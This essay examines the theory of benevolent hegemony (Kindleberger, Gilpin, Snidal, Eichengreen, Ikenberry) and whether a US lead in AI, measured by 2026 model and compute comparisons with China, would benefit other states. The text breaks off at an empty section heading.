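# Benevolent hegemony and the case for one state leading in AI

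## What benevolent hegemony means and why AI raises the question again

Benevolent hegemony is one state's dominance over others on terms that its defenders believe are good for the others as well. Writers have described nineteenth-century Britain this way and, far more often, the United States since 1945. The underlying question is whether one state's dominance can be good for everyone else.

AI adds a new question to the debate over benevolent hegemony. If a dominant state once did the world good with its navy or its currency, would a state that dominated AI also do good? American companies, including Anthropic, build the most capable AI systems in the world. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) urges the United States and its allies to turn their lead over China into a commanding one.

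### Hegemony, empire, unipolarity and primacy

Hegemony is one state's dominant power and influence over other, formally independent states. It differs from empire in that the dominant state does not rule the others. Nineteenth-century Britain had both. It ruled India through its own officials but never ruled Argentina. British investors owned much of Argentina's railway network and British buyers took much of its exports, so Argentine governments had good reason to keep Britain satisfied.

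Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state has no rival of comparable strength. Hegemony can exist without unipolarity, as it did after 1945, when the United States led Western Europe and Japan through loans, bases and alliances while the Soviet Union, a comparable military power, dominated Eastern Europe. The United States became unrivalled only when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Primacy is the policy of keeping one's own state the strongest in the world. A government can pursue primacy and fail, and a state can also become unrivalled because its competitor collapsed.

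People who argue about American power often use these words interchangeably, which leads to faulty conclusions. The United States was the strongest state after 1991, but this does not establish that others followed its lead, still less that it was right to spend money and lives on staying strongest. The same distinctions apply to AI unipolarity, a situation in which one state, or a bloc it leads, has AI so far ahead of everyone else's that no other state can match the power it gives. Such a state would not automatically lead others, let alone lead them well.

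### Sea lanes and cloud accounts

Much of the traditional case for hegemony rests on public goods, meaning benefits from which nobody can be excluded and which one party's use does not reduce for others. According to one influential theory, an open world order needs a dominant state because nobody else will supply these goods. Open sea lanes are the usual example. When a navy clears pirates from a shipping route, ships from countries that paid nothing towards the patrols benefit too, and one ship's use leaves the route no less safe for others. A navy can also close a strait to an enemy, as happened to Germany in 1914, but in peacetime almost everyone benefits from open sea lanes.

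A cloud service is different because the supplier can close a customer's account. That makes it an excludable good, a benefit that its supplier can withhold from chosen parties. Access to frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, mostly works this way because the model runs in a data centre and users send it requests. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that technology firms could use that position against weaker states. In a dispute over taxation or content moderation, they could cut a country off from data, models or compute (the computing power on which AI runs).

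Some AI comes closer to a public good. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Nobody can recall such a model, so poor countries can keep using it, and so can criminals. The strongest open-weight model in June 2026 probably came from China, the runner-up in the AI race. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ranked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models.

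The leading state's benevolence matters more with AI than it did with sea power. A foreign shipowner had little need to care whether the Royal Navy wished him well, but a foreign government whose hospitals and ministries run on an American model has to care a good deal about what Washington and the company that makes the model will want next year.

### Three claims in one word

The word "benevolent" conflates three claims that can be true or false independently: that the dominant state means well, that its dominance has good effects, and that others have reason to accept that dominance.

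Showing that a dominant state's leaders are sincere, or that the state is selfish, does not settle whether it does good. A government may intervene abroad to protect civilians and make the war there worse. Britain policed the seas largely to protect its own trade, but this also made other nations' ships safer.

Claims about effects also need a comparison. Dominance by one state could be better than competition among several armed rivals or dominance by a crueller state, and still be worse than a settlement in which no state dominates. Defenders and critics often pick different comparisons, so they don't answer each other's arguments. Anthropic's paper mainly compares an American lead with a world in which the Chinese Communist Party is level or ahead. Showing that an American lead is better than that world may not show that it is better than other alternatives.

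Whether states have good reason to accept a hegemon's dominance is a separate question from whether the hegemon is benevolent. A tenant whose kind landlord can evict him on a whim may live comfortably and still object to the arrangement. Philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. A small state under a generous hegemon could make the same complaint. Even if it outwardly consented, it might have done so out of fear or because it had no alternative. But a state might have good reason to accept a self-interested leader if rules limited what that leader could do.

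### How far ahead the United States is

Segal, a technology policy specialist at the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. But every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from test results. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

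Other countries are far behind the United States and China. Segal counts three notable European models in 2024, compared with forty American and fifteen Chinese ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes Mistral as the only European AI company that matters, and its best model ranked 114th on a leaderboard he consulted. Middle powers, states that have real resources but cannot match the United States or China on their own, hope instead to win a place in some part of the supply chain.

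Estimates of how close China has come vary with who measures it and how. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, it found a lag of about eight months.

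CAISI's method helps explain how such different impressions arise. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The evaluators find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then check when American models reached the same level as the Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

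A single test can hide that distance. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78, so a gap on one test means very little unless one knows what the test was. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model appeared only about two months behind. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, so some suspicion is fair, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

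During 2026 the gap narrowed and then seems to have widened. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from the previous December, and in cyber tasks it matched one from February. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost about half as much per task as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that it was weaker at hacking than the best American models. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

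By early December no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's general index. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index. It fell partly because Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, adding harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a weakness that the old ones had missed. That seems plausible given CAISI's experience with unpublished tests, though one edition of one index is thin evidence for a trend. In late November, the headline of Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag at up to nine months.

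### Shares of computing power

The American lead is much larger in chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A neutral estimate supports the 2026 figure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million or so, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, which gives Huawei roughly 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

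Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's accumulated stock of AI compute, rather than one year's output, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American firms. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and computers that Chinese firms rent abroad. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute, and counting them would raise the Chinese share to perhaps 8 per cent. Segal gives China 15 per cent and the United States about 75 per cent in May 2025, but he compares the performance of clusters of linked chips by country, while Epoch AI counts chips by owner.

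Individual data centres show the same disparity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite photographs of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Oddly, China's models are only months behind even though it has so few of the chips. Anthropic attributes this to talent combined with evasion of export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. 祁 gives more credit to Chinese engineers' efficiency with scarce hardware. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a government can try to stop smuggling and distillation but can do little about good engineering abroad.

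China is close behind the United States, so AI unipolarity is still only a prospect, as its advocates acknowledge. Anthropic describes American models as at least several months ahead and says policy might still secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The US government only partly controls the country's lead in AI, because private companies own the technology and allies make essential parts of it. Industry produces over 90 per cent of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind them.

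### Why a lead of months could matter

A lead of a few months would matter little in most industries, but it may matter more in AI because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Segal notes that if models can improve themselves rapidly, and if progress keeps demanding huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, the middle powers may never catch up. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound, since more chips allow more experiments, which yield better methods. An eight-month lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. A runaway leader is therefore easier to imagine in AI than it was in steel or oil, though not guaranteed.

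A hegemon that depends on foreign workers, customers and soldiers has a selfish reason to treat them decently, and AI that could do their work would weaken that reason. Ferguson borrows an analogy from another historian, Matthew Lowenstein. Horses did well out of human dominance while people had work for them, and Britain had 3.3 million of them in 1911. By 1965, only 21,000 still worked on British farms. Lowenstein was worried about superintelligent machines and humanity rather than relations between states, and the analogy is imperfect, but part of the reasoning carries over.

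### The positions and the points in dispute

Hegemonic stability theorists argue that an open and stable international order needs one dominant state to supply or enforce it. Liberal defenders of American primacy stress alliances, open markets and rules that also limit the leader. Neoconservatives trust American principles and the willingness to back them with force. People who want US-led democracies to dominate AI draw on all three views. The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong uses "hegemony" in a narrower sense and contrasts it with humane authority, which is leadership that others follow because it is moral and keeps its word to all. Sceptics think that dominant states serve themselves first, however they describe their leadership.

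They disagree on a few questions. Can benefits to the world justify a state in favouring itself? Who gains from the public goods that a dominant state supplies, with the dollar as the test case? How does unchecked power affect good intentions, and would AI remove the limits that earlier dominant states faced? Does the leading state share the technology with others? Could it bind itself, so that other states need not rely on its goodwill?

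## The theory that an open world order needs one dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the American economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country took responsibility for stabilising the world economy. Britain had done so before 1914 and the United States did so after 1945, but he wrote that in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". In *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, Eichengreen and DeLong count the need for such a country among the three main lessons they took from his work.

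### What a leader has to do in a crisis

Kindleberger thought that a leading country had to keep its market open to goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, make long-term loans abroad during downturns, and supply cash in a panic. A central bank does the last of these for its own country's banks, as their lender of last resort, but nobody did it for the world.

The United States had the money but did none of these things reliably. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) described how the Wall Street boom that began in 1928 cut off American lending to Germany, Australia and Argentina. After the crash, New York banks stopped financing dealers in imported commodities, and the prices of coffee, copper and rubber fell by 10 to 25 per cent. In June 1930 Congress passed the Hawley-Smoot tariff, and more than forty countries retaliated. When a banking panic spread from Austria to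 Germany and Britain in 1931, the Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to central Europe. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to raise loans for Austria, but it was too small. France and the United States did not yet see the rescue as their job.

Kindleberger called what was missing "leadership". *A Simple Analytic of a Selfish Hegemon* (Hamada, 1995) reports that he disliked the word "hegemony" because it had overtones of force and threat, and *Influence and Hegemony* (Reich and Lebow, 2017) says he railed against it. The political scientist Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980 but didn't accept it.

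Kindleberger's experience probably influenced his theory. He had lived through the Depression, and in 1947 he was one of three young economists at the State Department whose proposal became the basis of the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, calls the theory the Marshall Plan "writ large". But Kindleberger did not think one country should lead for ever. He was most attracted to a future in which states handed economic sovereignty to international institutions, though he thought it perhaps the least likely.

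### Why one state would pay for everyone

If economic stability is a public good, every government is tempted to let others pay for it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why this temptation often keeps groups from supplying things that all their members want. He allowed for an exception, the "privileged group", in which at least one member gains so much from the good that it would rather pay the whole cost than go without.

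Suppose an emergency fund for the world's banks is worth 200 to the world and costs 60. A state that receives 40 per cent of the benefit gains 80, so it will pay the full cost itself and still come out 20 ahead. Everyone else gets benefits worth 120 for nothing. If the state's share falls to 25 per cent, it gains only 50, which is less than the cost, and it stops paying. The world may then lose a fund worth more than three times its cost.

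The dominant state doesn't have to be generous to sustain an open order. Hamada compares it to a lord who owns most of a manor and builds roads and irrigation for his own benefit, which the small farmers use free of charge. He thinks the United States was always selfish, but that at the height of its power its interests roughly coincided with the world's.

Hamada also works out what happens as the dominant country's share of the world's population shrinks. In his model, two countries divide the world's people between them, and ideally everyone would give a third of their income to public goods. When each country decides selfishly, the smaller one gives nothing if it has two-fifths of the world's people or fewer. The larger one still gives a third of its own citizens' income, so total supply falls as its population share falls. The world spends 30 per cent of its income on public goods in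 this model if the dominant country has 90 per cent of the people, and only 20 per cent if it has 60 per cent.

### Gilpin's cycle of rise and decline

The political scientist Robert Gilpin agreed that a liberal world economy needed a dominant power, but in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he argued that the strongest states create an international order to advance their own interests. Dominance is profitable at first, but it grows more expensive because the leader has to maintain fleets and garrisons, its allies leave much of the defence to it, and its own citizens want to consume more. Meanwhile, the techniques that made it rich and strong spread to other countries. Eventually a challenger expects to gain more from changing the rules than it would lose in the attempt, and in Gilpin's reading of history a great war has usually decided the outcome. The argument depends on technology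 spreading, which a leader in AI might be able to prevent.

By 1987, Cohen reports, Gilpin was arguing that American dominance, though selfish, had served the world as well as the United States, by holding back protectionism and managing financial crises. He was gloomy about what would follow it.

### Who pays

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a benevolent strand of the theory from a coercive one. In the benevolent strand, which is close to Kindleberger's view, the dominant state pays to maintain the order and every state gains. Small states do especially well because they contribute little or nothing. In the coercive strand, the dominant state makes others contribute, much as a government collects taxes, and it may keep most or all of the benefit.

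Coercion does not necessarily leave the others worse off. In the example of the emergency fund, a dominant state with 40 per cent of the benefit could force the rest of the world to pay the full cost of 60. The others would still be 60 better off than with no fund. But a state that can compel payment may also be able to charge them 130, which would leave them 10 worse off than with no fund.

A dominant state might not use its power to punish. Eichengreen (1987) modelled two countries with fixed exchange rates in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*. Either can devalue its currency, which makes its exports cheaper and takes output worth *g* from the other. Each devaluation also disrupts trade at a total cost *c*, which the two countries bear in proportion to their size. A small country with a share *s* of world output will therefore devalue if *g* is greater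 than *sc* and it expects no retaliation. The large country can win back its lost output by devaluing too, but it gains from doing so only if *g* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*.

Suppose *g* is 30 and *c* is 100. If the countries are the same size, each would bear 50 of the disruption to gain 30, so neither devalues. If the small one has a tenth of world output, it bears only 10 and gains 20 overall. Retaliating would recover 30 for the large one but cause it 90 in disruption. The devaluation would cost it 120, so it would do better to pay the small country a little over 20 not to devalue. The more dominant a country is in this model, therefore, the more it prefers bribes to punishment, which favours the benevolent strand. The result could change if a dominant state faced many such decisions, because it might punish one country at a loss to deter the rest.

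### The evidence from trade

The political scientist Stephen Krasner tested the link between dominance and open trade in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). He expected trade to be most open when a dominant state was rising, because such a state gains from openness and has the power to get other states to open their markets. Cohen recounts that Krasner divided the years from 1820 to the 1970s into six periods, and his argument explained only half of them. The interwar years are hard to explain with any theory based on power alone. Kindleberger could say that the United States was able but unwilling to lead, but that unwillingness would also need explaining.

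Krasner and Gilpin also expected trade to suffer as American power declined. The decline looked real at the time. The American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to under a quarter by 1975, and the American share of world trade fell from about 33 per cent in 1948 to under 24 per cent by the mid-1970s. Yet governments kept cutting tariffs. Hamada puts average tariffs on manufactures after the trade talks of 1974–79 at 4.9 per cent in the United States, 5.4 in Japan and 6.0 in the European Community. The next round cut the industrial countries' average from 6.2 per cent to 3.7. Trade did not collapse, but it did not simply become freer either, because governments put up other barriers, including "voluntary" limits that importing countries pressed exporters to accept.

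The British scholar Susan Strange argued in 1987 that American dominance had never ended, pointing to the dollar and to American strength in technology and services. Krasner and Keohane later conceded much of her point. Her argument would explain why one of the theory's predictions failed, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If trade stays open while the leader's share of the world economy falls by a quarter or more, a defender can always say that the share has not fallen far enough.

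The theory also generalises from only two dominant states, Britain and the United States, and Britain may not qualify. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) already noted research that doubted whether nineteenth-century Britain was hegemonic in any meaningful sense. In *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, the historian O'Brien argues that the differences between the two states' economies, armed forces and finances overwhelm the similarities.

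### The evidence from money

Eichengreen asked whether a dominant state explained how each of three monetary systems started, how it ran and why it broke down. The systems were the gold standard before 1914, its revival between the wars, and the Bretton Woods system, which the Allies designed in 1944. Under Bretton Woods, other currencies had fixed values in dollars, and the dollar had a fixed value in gold.

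The best evidence for the theory comes from the interwar years. Before the First World War, the Bank of England could set an interest rate to which other central banks adjusted. Between the wars, no central bank was strong enough to lead the others, and London, Paris and New York competed for gold by raising interest rates. France's share of the world's monetary gold rose from 13 to 28 per cent between 1928 and 1932. By the end of 1932, France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent, which pushed down prices everywhere else.

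Still, other countries joined Britain on the gold standard in the 1870s largely because new silver discoveries threatened them with inflation, not because Britain forced or persuaded them. Britain had by then been almost alone on gold for half a century. The system also did not benefit everyone. When the Bank of England raised its interest rate, money flowed to London, and continental central banks protected themselves by drawing funds from poorer countries, which then suffered the crises. Eichengreen concludes that the wealthy European countries dominated the system as a group and kept the benefits of stability for themselves. This fits the coercive strand of the theory, although no single state was in charge. In the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England would have been a borrower rather than a lender of last resort.

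American power was much greater after 1945, and Eichengreen finds the benevolent strand most convincing for this period. The United States gave Europe $11.6 billion in Marshall Plan grants between 1948 and 1952 and accepted European and Japanese exports even when governments there gave the exports special help. But it could not dictate the rules. At Bretton Woods, Britain, though weakened by the war, won the right for countries to devalue when their economies were seriously out of balance and to control movements of capital, both against American wishes. In the 1960s the United States needed other rich countries to help it defend the system. Between late 1967 and March 1968, those countries supplied about a quarter of the $3 billion of gold that they and the United States sold to hold its price down.

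Eichengreen also casts doubt on the case on which Kindleberger built his theory. Britain raised $650 million in New York and Paris in 1931 with little delay. Countries under pressure received about $1 billion in all, roughly a tenth of international short-term debt. A bigger loan might have saved the pound if investors had merely panicked, but would only have postponed its fall if they had good reason to doubt it. Historians disagree about which was true, and the loan would in any case have had to be extremely large, even by the standards of American dominance after 1944. Kindleberger could reply that with a proper leader the crisis should never have reached that point, but that claim is harder to check.

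A system that relies on one country can also undermine that country. Under Bretton Woods, other governments needed more dollars as trade grew. This gave the United States a hegemonic rent, an advantage it drew from supplying the currency. But the more dollars they held, the less able the United States was to redeem them in gold. From 1965 foreign governments' dollar claims exceeded its gold reserves, and in 1971 it stopped redeeming dollars for gold.

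### Whether several states could do it

Eichengreen found that governments negotiated and cooperated throughout this history, even when one of them was dominant. Keohane had asked in *After Hegemony* (1984) why they could not keep cooperating without a dominant state, since Olson's logic does not require that only one country maintain an open order.

The emergency fund shows how this could work. If three states each receive 15 per cent of the benefit, each gains 30. They can split the cost of 60 and each come out 10 ahead, but none of them would pay alone. If one drops out, the other two together gain only the 60 they would have to pay, so they may well give up. A state that tries to save its contribution of 20 therefore risks losing a benefit of 30. The economist Thomas Schelling described groups of this kind, small enough for each member to make its contribution depend on the others'.

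Snidal went further and argued that a dominant state's decline could leave the world better off. His models are more formal, but extending the example shows how this might happen. Suppose that spending another 60 on the fund would add benefits worth 100. A dominant state with 40 per cent of the benefit would gain only 40 from the addition and refuse to pay, and the other states might be too small and numerous to organise. But if the dominant state shrank to 25 per cent while three others grew to 15 per cent each, the four would gain 70 together and could agree to pay for it. The world's net benefit would rise from 140 to 180. If the four shared the cost of the whole fund in proportion to their gains, even the former leader would do better, with a net gain of 32 instead of 20. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's argument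 was faulty but reached much the same conclusion with a different model.

Cooperation becomes easier when governments expect to deal with one another for a long time, because a state that cheats can lose the benefits of future cooperation. Keohane thought that international institutions help by setting out what each state has promised and making violations easier to spot. A dominant state may set up these institutions, but other states have reason to keep them going when its power fades.

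A group of states can agree that someone must pay and still fight over who. In *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, Hausken and Plümper (1997) find several stable outcomes when large states lead jointly. Different states pay in each, and every state prefers an outcome in which it does not pay. A single leader avoids that bargaining. Eichengreen and DeLong thought the euro crisis of 2012 showed this problem, as Germany declined to act as leader and more than two dozen EU governments struggled to agree. Weeks after they wrote, the president of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and the panic eased. The bank needed Germany's acquiescence, but it did much of the job that Kindleberger assigned to a dominant country.

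In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) suggest that the distribution of power changes the kind of cooperation as well as the amount. In their model, the leading state chooses how much effort to demand, and other states decide whether to join. A very large leader gathers a narrow group that contributes a lot and builds institutions. A smaller leader gathers a broader group that contributes less, so participation generally rises as the leader declines.

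### Whether free trade is a public good at all

The theory depends on open trade being a benefit that no country can be denied. The political scientist John Conybeare argued in 1984 that free trade is in fact an excludable good, because a government can put a tariff on one country's goods and not another's. He also argued that one exporter's success in a foreign market can come at a rival's expense.

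He also thought that a selfish dominant state might prefer tariffs. If a country buys enough of a product to affect its world price, it can tax imports and foreign sellers will cut their prices to keep selling there, so they pay part of the tax. Nineteenth-century Britain seems to have given up this advantage by choosing free trade. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports one estimate that free trade cost Britain at most 4 per cent of its national income. Another put the loss at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less after that, with a gain if Britain's example led other countries to cut their own tariffs. If the second estimate is right, Britain did not need to be especially generous to choose free trade.

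Gowa thinks the critics overstate their case. A dominant state that cares about its reputation may decline to exploit its trading partners today because it wants their business later. Cooperation among several states is also harder than Snidal's reasoning might suggest, because each state may not know what the others are doing and has to guess how they will respond. In her view, the theory's worst fault is that it neglects politics. Trade can make a future enemy stronger, so a government has reason to open its market to some countries and not to others. The United States applies the same logic when it restricts exports of AI chips to China.

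Hausken and Plümper offer a sensible middle position. Governments can usually shut a country out, but monitoring it and enforcing the exclusion takes money and political effort. When exclusion is difficult, open trade comes close to being a public good. International rules can also make the benefits more widely available. Stone and colleagues point out that members of the world trading system extend most concessions to all other members because negotiating with each separately would cost too much, but that China and Russia spent years trying to get in.

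Access to a frontier AI model fits this version of the theory badly, because a supplier can shut out a foreign customer and lose little besides the revenue. Hamada notes that small countries can exploit large ones over public goods, but that large countries can use their market power to exploit small ones over private goods.

### How much of the theory survives

Stone and colleagues call hegemonic stability theory "rather thoroughly discredited". That seems fair for the strong claim that one dominant state is both necessary and sufficient for an open order. The more modest claim that power matters has held up much better. A state with a large share of the world economy has more reason than a small one to pay for stability, and in 1947 only the United States could have financed Europe's recovery. In 1993, the political scientist David Lake reviewed two decades of the debate and warned against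 discarding the theory's insight that a world economy has political foundations.

The evidence supports a dominant state's role in founding an order more than its role in maintaining it permanently. Eichengreen warned against basing a new system on any one country's lead, because economic dominance is temporary and monetary reform is costly.

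## The liberal defence of American primacy

If a country's dominance is temporary, its government has a reason to build something that will outlast it. The Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry based the best-known liberal defence of American leadership on this idea. In *After Victory* (2000), he asked why the United States, which could have bullied almost any country in 1945, set up institutions that limited its own freedom of action, and why much weaker countries chose to tie themselves to it.

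Ikenberry argued for strategic restraint, in which a strong state deliberately accepts limits on its power so that weaker states will consent to its lead. His argument could work for a leading state with ordinary selfish motives, while neoconservatives rest more of their case on American principles.

### A bargain between strong and weak states

The winner of a great war gains what Ikenberry calls a windfall of power, and a decisive lead in AI might one day bring a similar windfall without a war. The winner can dominate other states, abandon them to their disputes, or try to turn its advantage into an order they will accept even after that advantage has shrunk. Weaker states have reason to fear both domination and abandonment, so a winner that wants a lasting order has to reassure them. It accepts limits on how it uses its power, and in return they accept its lead and agree to rules that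 suit it.

Suppose a leader and its partners divide gains of 100 in each of two periods. If power alone settles the split, the leader takes 80 in the first period but only 40 in the second, after it has declined. Rules that gave it 60 each time would leave its total at 120 and its partners' total at 80, the same as before. But without rules, each side might also spend 10 per period threatening or resisting the other. With rules, each side would save that 20 over the two periods, and the leader would trade some income now for more secure income later.

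The leader would be tempted to cheat in the first period, when it could take 80 instead of 60, and its partners would be tempted in the second, when they could take 60 instead of 40. Ikenberry expects institutions to keep both sides to the bargain because leaving gets harder with time. Once armies have trained together for decades and firms have invested on the assumption that a market will stay open, a government would lose a great deal by leaving.

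He compares the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winners cannot use their term in office to shut it out for good. A constitution limits what he calls the "returns to power", and he thinks that international institutions can partly do the same.

### Why a democracy's promises are easier to believe

Ikenberry thinks other states have more reason to believe a democracy's treaty commitments than a dictator's. In *Power and liberal order* (2005), he argued that the United States makes foreign policy openly and through regular procedures, so its decisions surprise other governments less. Allies also have what he calls "voice opportunities", chances to put their case to officials and members of Congress before Washington decides. And because a president shares power with Congress and the courts, reversing a major commitment should normally take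 time and the agreement of more than one person.

Ikenberry tested the argument on three peace settlements. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers discussed a general security guarantee, but it failed, in his view mainly because undemocratic governments could not make binding promises. Russian policy, for example, depended on the eccentric Tsar Alexander. In 1919 most of the leading victors were democracies and a bargain was possible, but Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and clumsy use of American power helped prevent it. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

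The theory rests on only three cases, and 1919 fits it poorly because democracies failed to strike the deal. Wilson may be to blame, but a theory about institutions is weaker if it has to explain many exceptions by blaming individual leaders. In the third case, as Ikenberry acknowledges, fear of the Soviet Union gave the allies another reason to stay together.

The collapse of the Soviet Union therefore provided a better test. If fear alone had held the allies together, Germany and Japan should have drifted away or begun balancing, which means arming, allying or otherwise acting to offset a stronger state's power. America's lead was also growing. Ikenberry (2002) notes in *America Unrivaled* that the American economy grew by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, compared with 15 per cent for the European Union and 9 per cent for Japan. Yet NATO and the alliance with Japan survived, and no major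 power organised a coalition against the United States.

This fits Ikenberry's theory, but it fits others too. William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College argued that the United States was too strong for balancing to work. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, thought balancing would come eventually because nothing restrains a state without rivals. Waltz could not say when, which makes his prediction hard to refute.

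The bargain was also better for some allies than for others. All of them got protection and access to American markets, and in return they gave the United States diplomatic and practical support. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), calls these benefits "services". While receiving them, West Germany and Japan went from defeated enemies to two of the world's three largest economies. But the European allies got an organisation in which they could act together, while the United States signed a separate treaty with each of its main allies in East Asia. Ikenberry himself saw in those separate treaties a hint of an imperial alternative, in which the leader deals with its clients one at a time.

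### The case for staying engaged

By 2012, after the Iraq War and the financial crisis, most scholars who wrote about American strategy wanted the United States to pull back. In *Don't Come Home, America* (2012/13), Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth defended "deep engagement", which meant keeping American security commitments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, stationing forces abroad and continuing to lead international institutions. They avoided the word "primacy" because the United States would still have more potential power than any other state even if it brought every soldier home.

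They judged the strategy by whether it served the American national interest. They thought other countries benefited too, often a great deal, but they were answering Americans who asked what they got for their money.

Their main claim is that American alliances dampen rivalry between other states. An alliance deters aggressors and makes the protected country feel safe enough not to build up forces that would alarm its neighbours. The best general evidence they cite is a study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds covering nearly two centuries. It found that defensive alliances discourage attacks and found no sign that countries with such allies start more disputes. They concede that Europe might well stay peaceful without American troops, although it might struggle to handle a conflict like the Balkan wars of the 1990s. They are more worried about East Asia, where an American withdrawal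 could lead Japan and South Korea to arm and China to respond.

Their evidence on nuclear weapons is more specific. When the Nixon administration began to reduce American commitments in Asia, South Korea took the first steps towards a bomb and arranged to buy a plutonium reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 the United States pressed it to stop and to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea's government later indicated that it would have to resume the programme if it lost American nuclear protection. American pressure also restrained Taiwan, which sought a nuclear capability during the Cold War. In these cases, doubt about American protection encouraged proliferation, and the threat of losing that protection gave Washington the leverage to stop the weapons programmes.

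On trade, they argue that peace among the major economies keeps markets open and that the US Navy helps to keep shipping cheap. They acknowledge that closing most sea lanes would make ships take longer routes rather than stop world trade, with the Strait of Hormuz as the notable exception. They also say that nothing in the large literature on cooperation suggests that a leader makes economic stability less likely. That goes too far, because Snidal had argued that a dominant state's decline could increase cooperation and leave the world better off.

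They also think the United States gets better terms by protecting its allies. Ikenberry asked current and former American officials about this by email, and they agreed that alliances helped in trade talks. One recalled that Washington kept asking for changes to its free trade agreement with South Korea after signing it, and "the Koreans took it all". Officials who manage alliances are likely to think well of them, so this is weak evidence on its own.

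If it is accurate, it also complicates the liberal case. A state that uses its partner's need for protection to reopen a signed agreement is exercising the kind of power that strategic restraint is supposed to limit. Brooks and colleagues say that institutions are worth having partly because the United States "is not strongly constrained" by them. Ikenberry wrote in *After Victory* that Washington tried to bind others while keeping itself as free as possible, but that the institutions inevitably limited it too. Perhaps weak limits are enough, since an ally can benefit from early warning and a hearing without being able to block an American decision, but such limits are much weaker than a constitution's.

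His co-authors had already put more weight on what the United States chooses to do. Brooks and Wohlforth recall in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that in 2002 they had urged the country to practise "restraint and magnanimity" because other states could no longer balance against it. When critics asked why a country under so little constraint should restrain itself, they had to admit that they had assumed the answer.

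### What it costs

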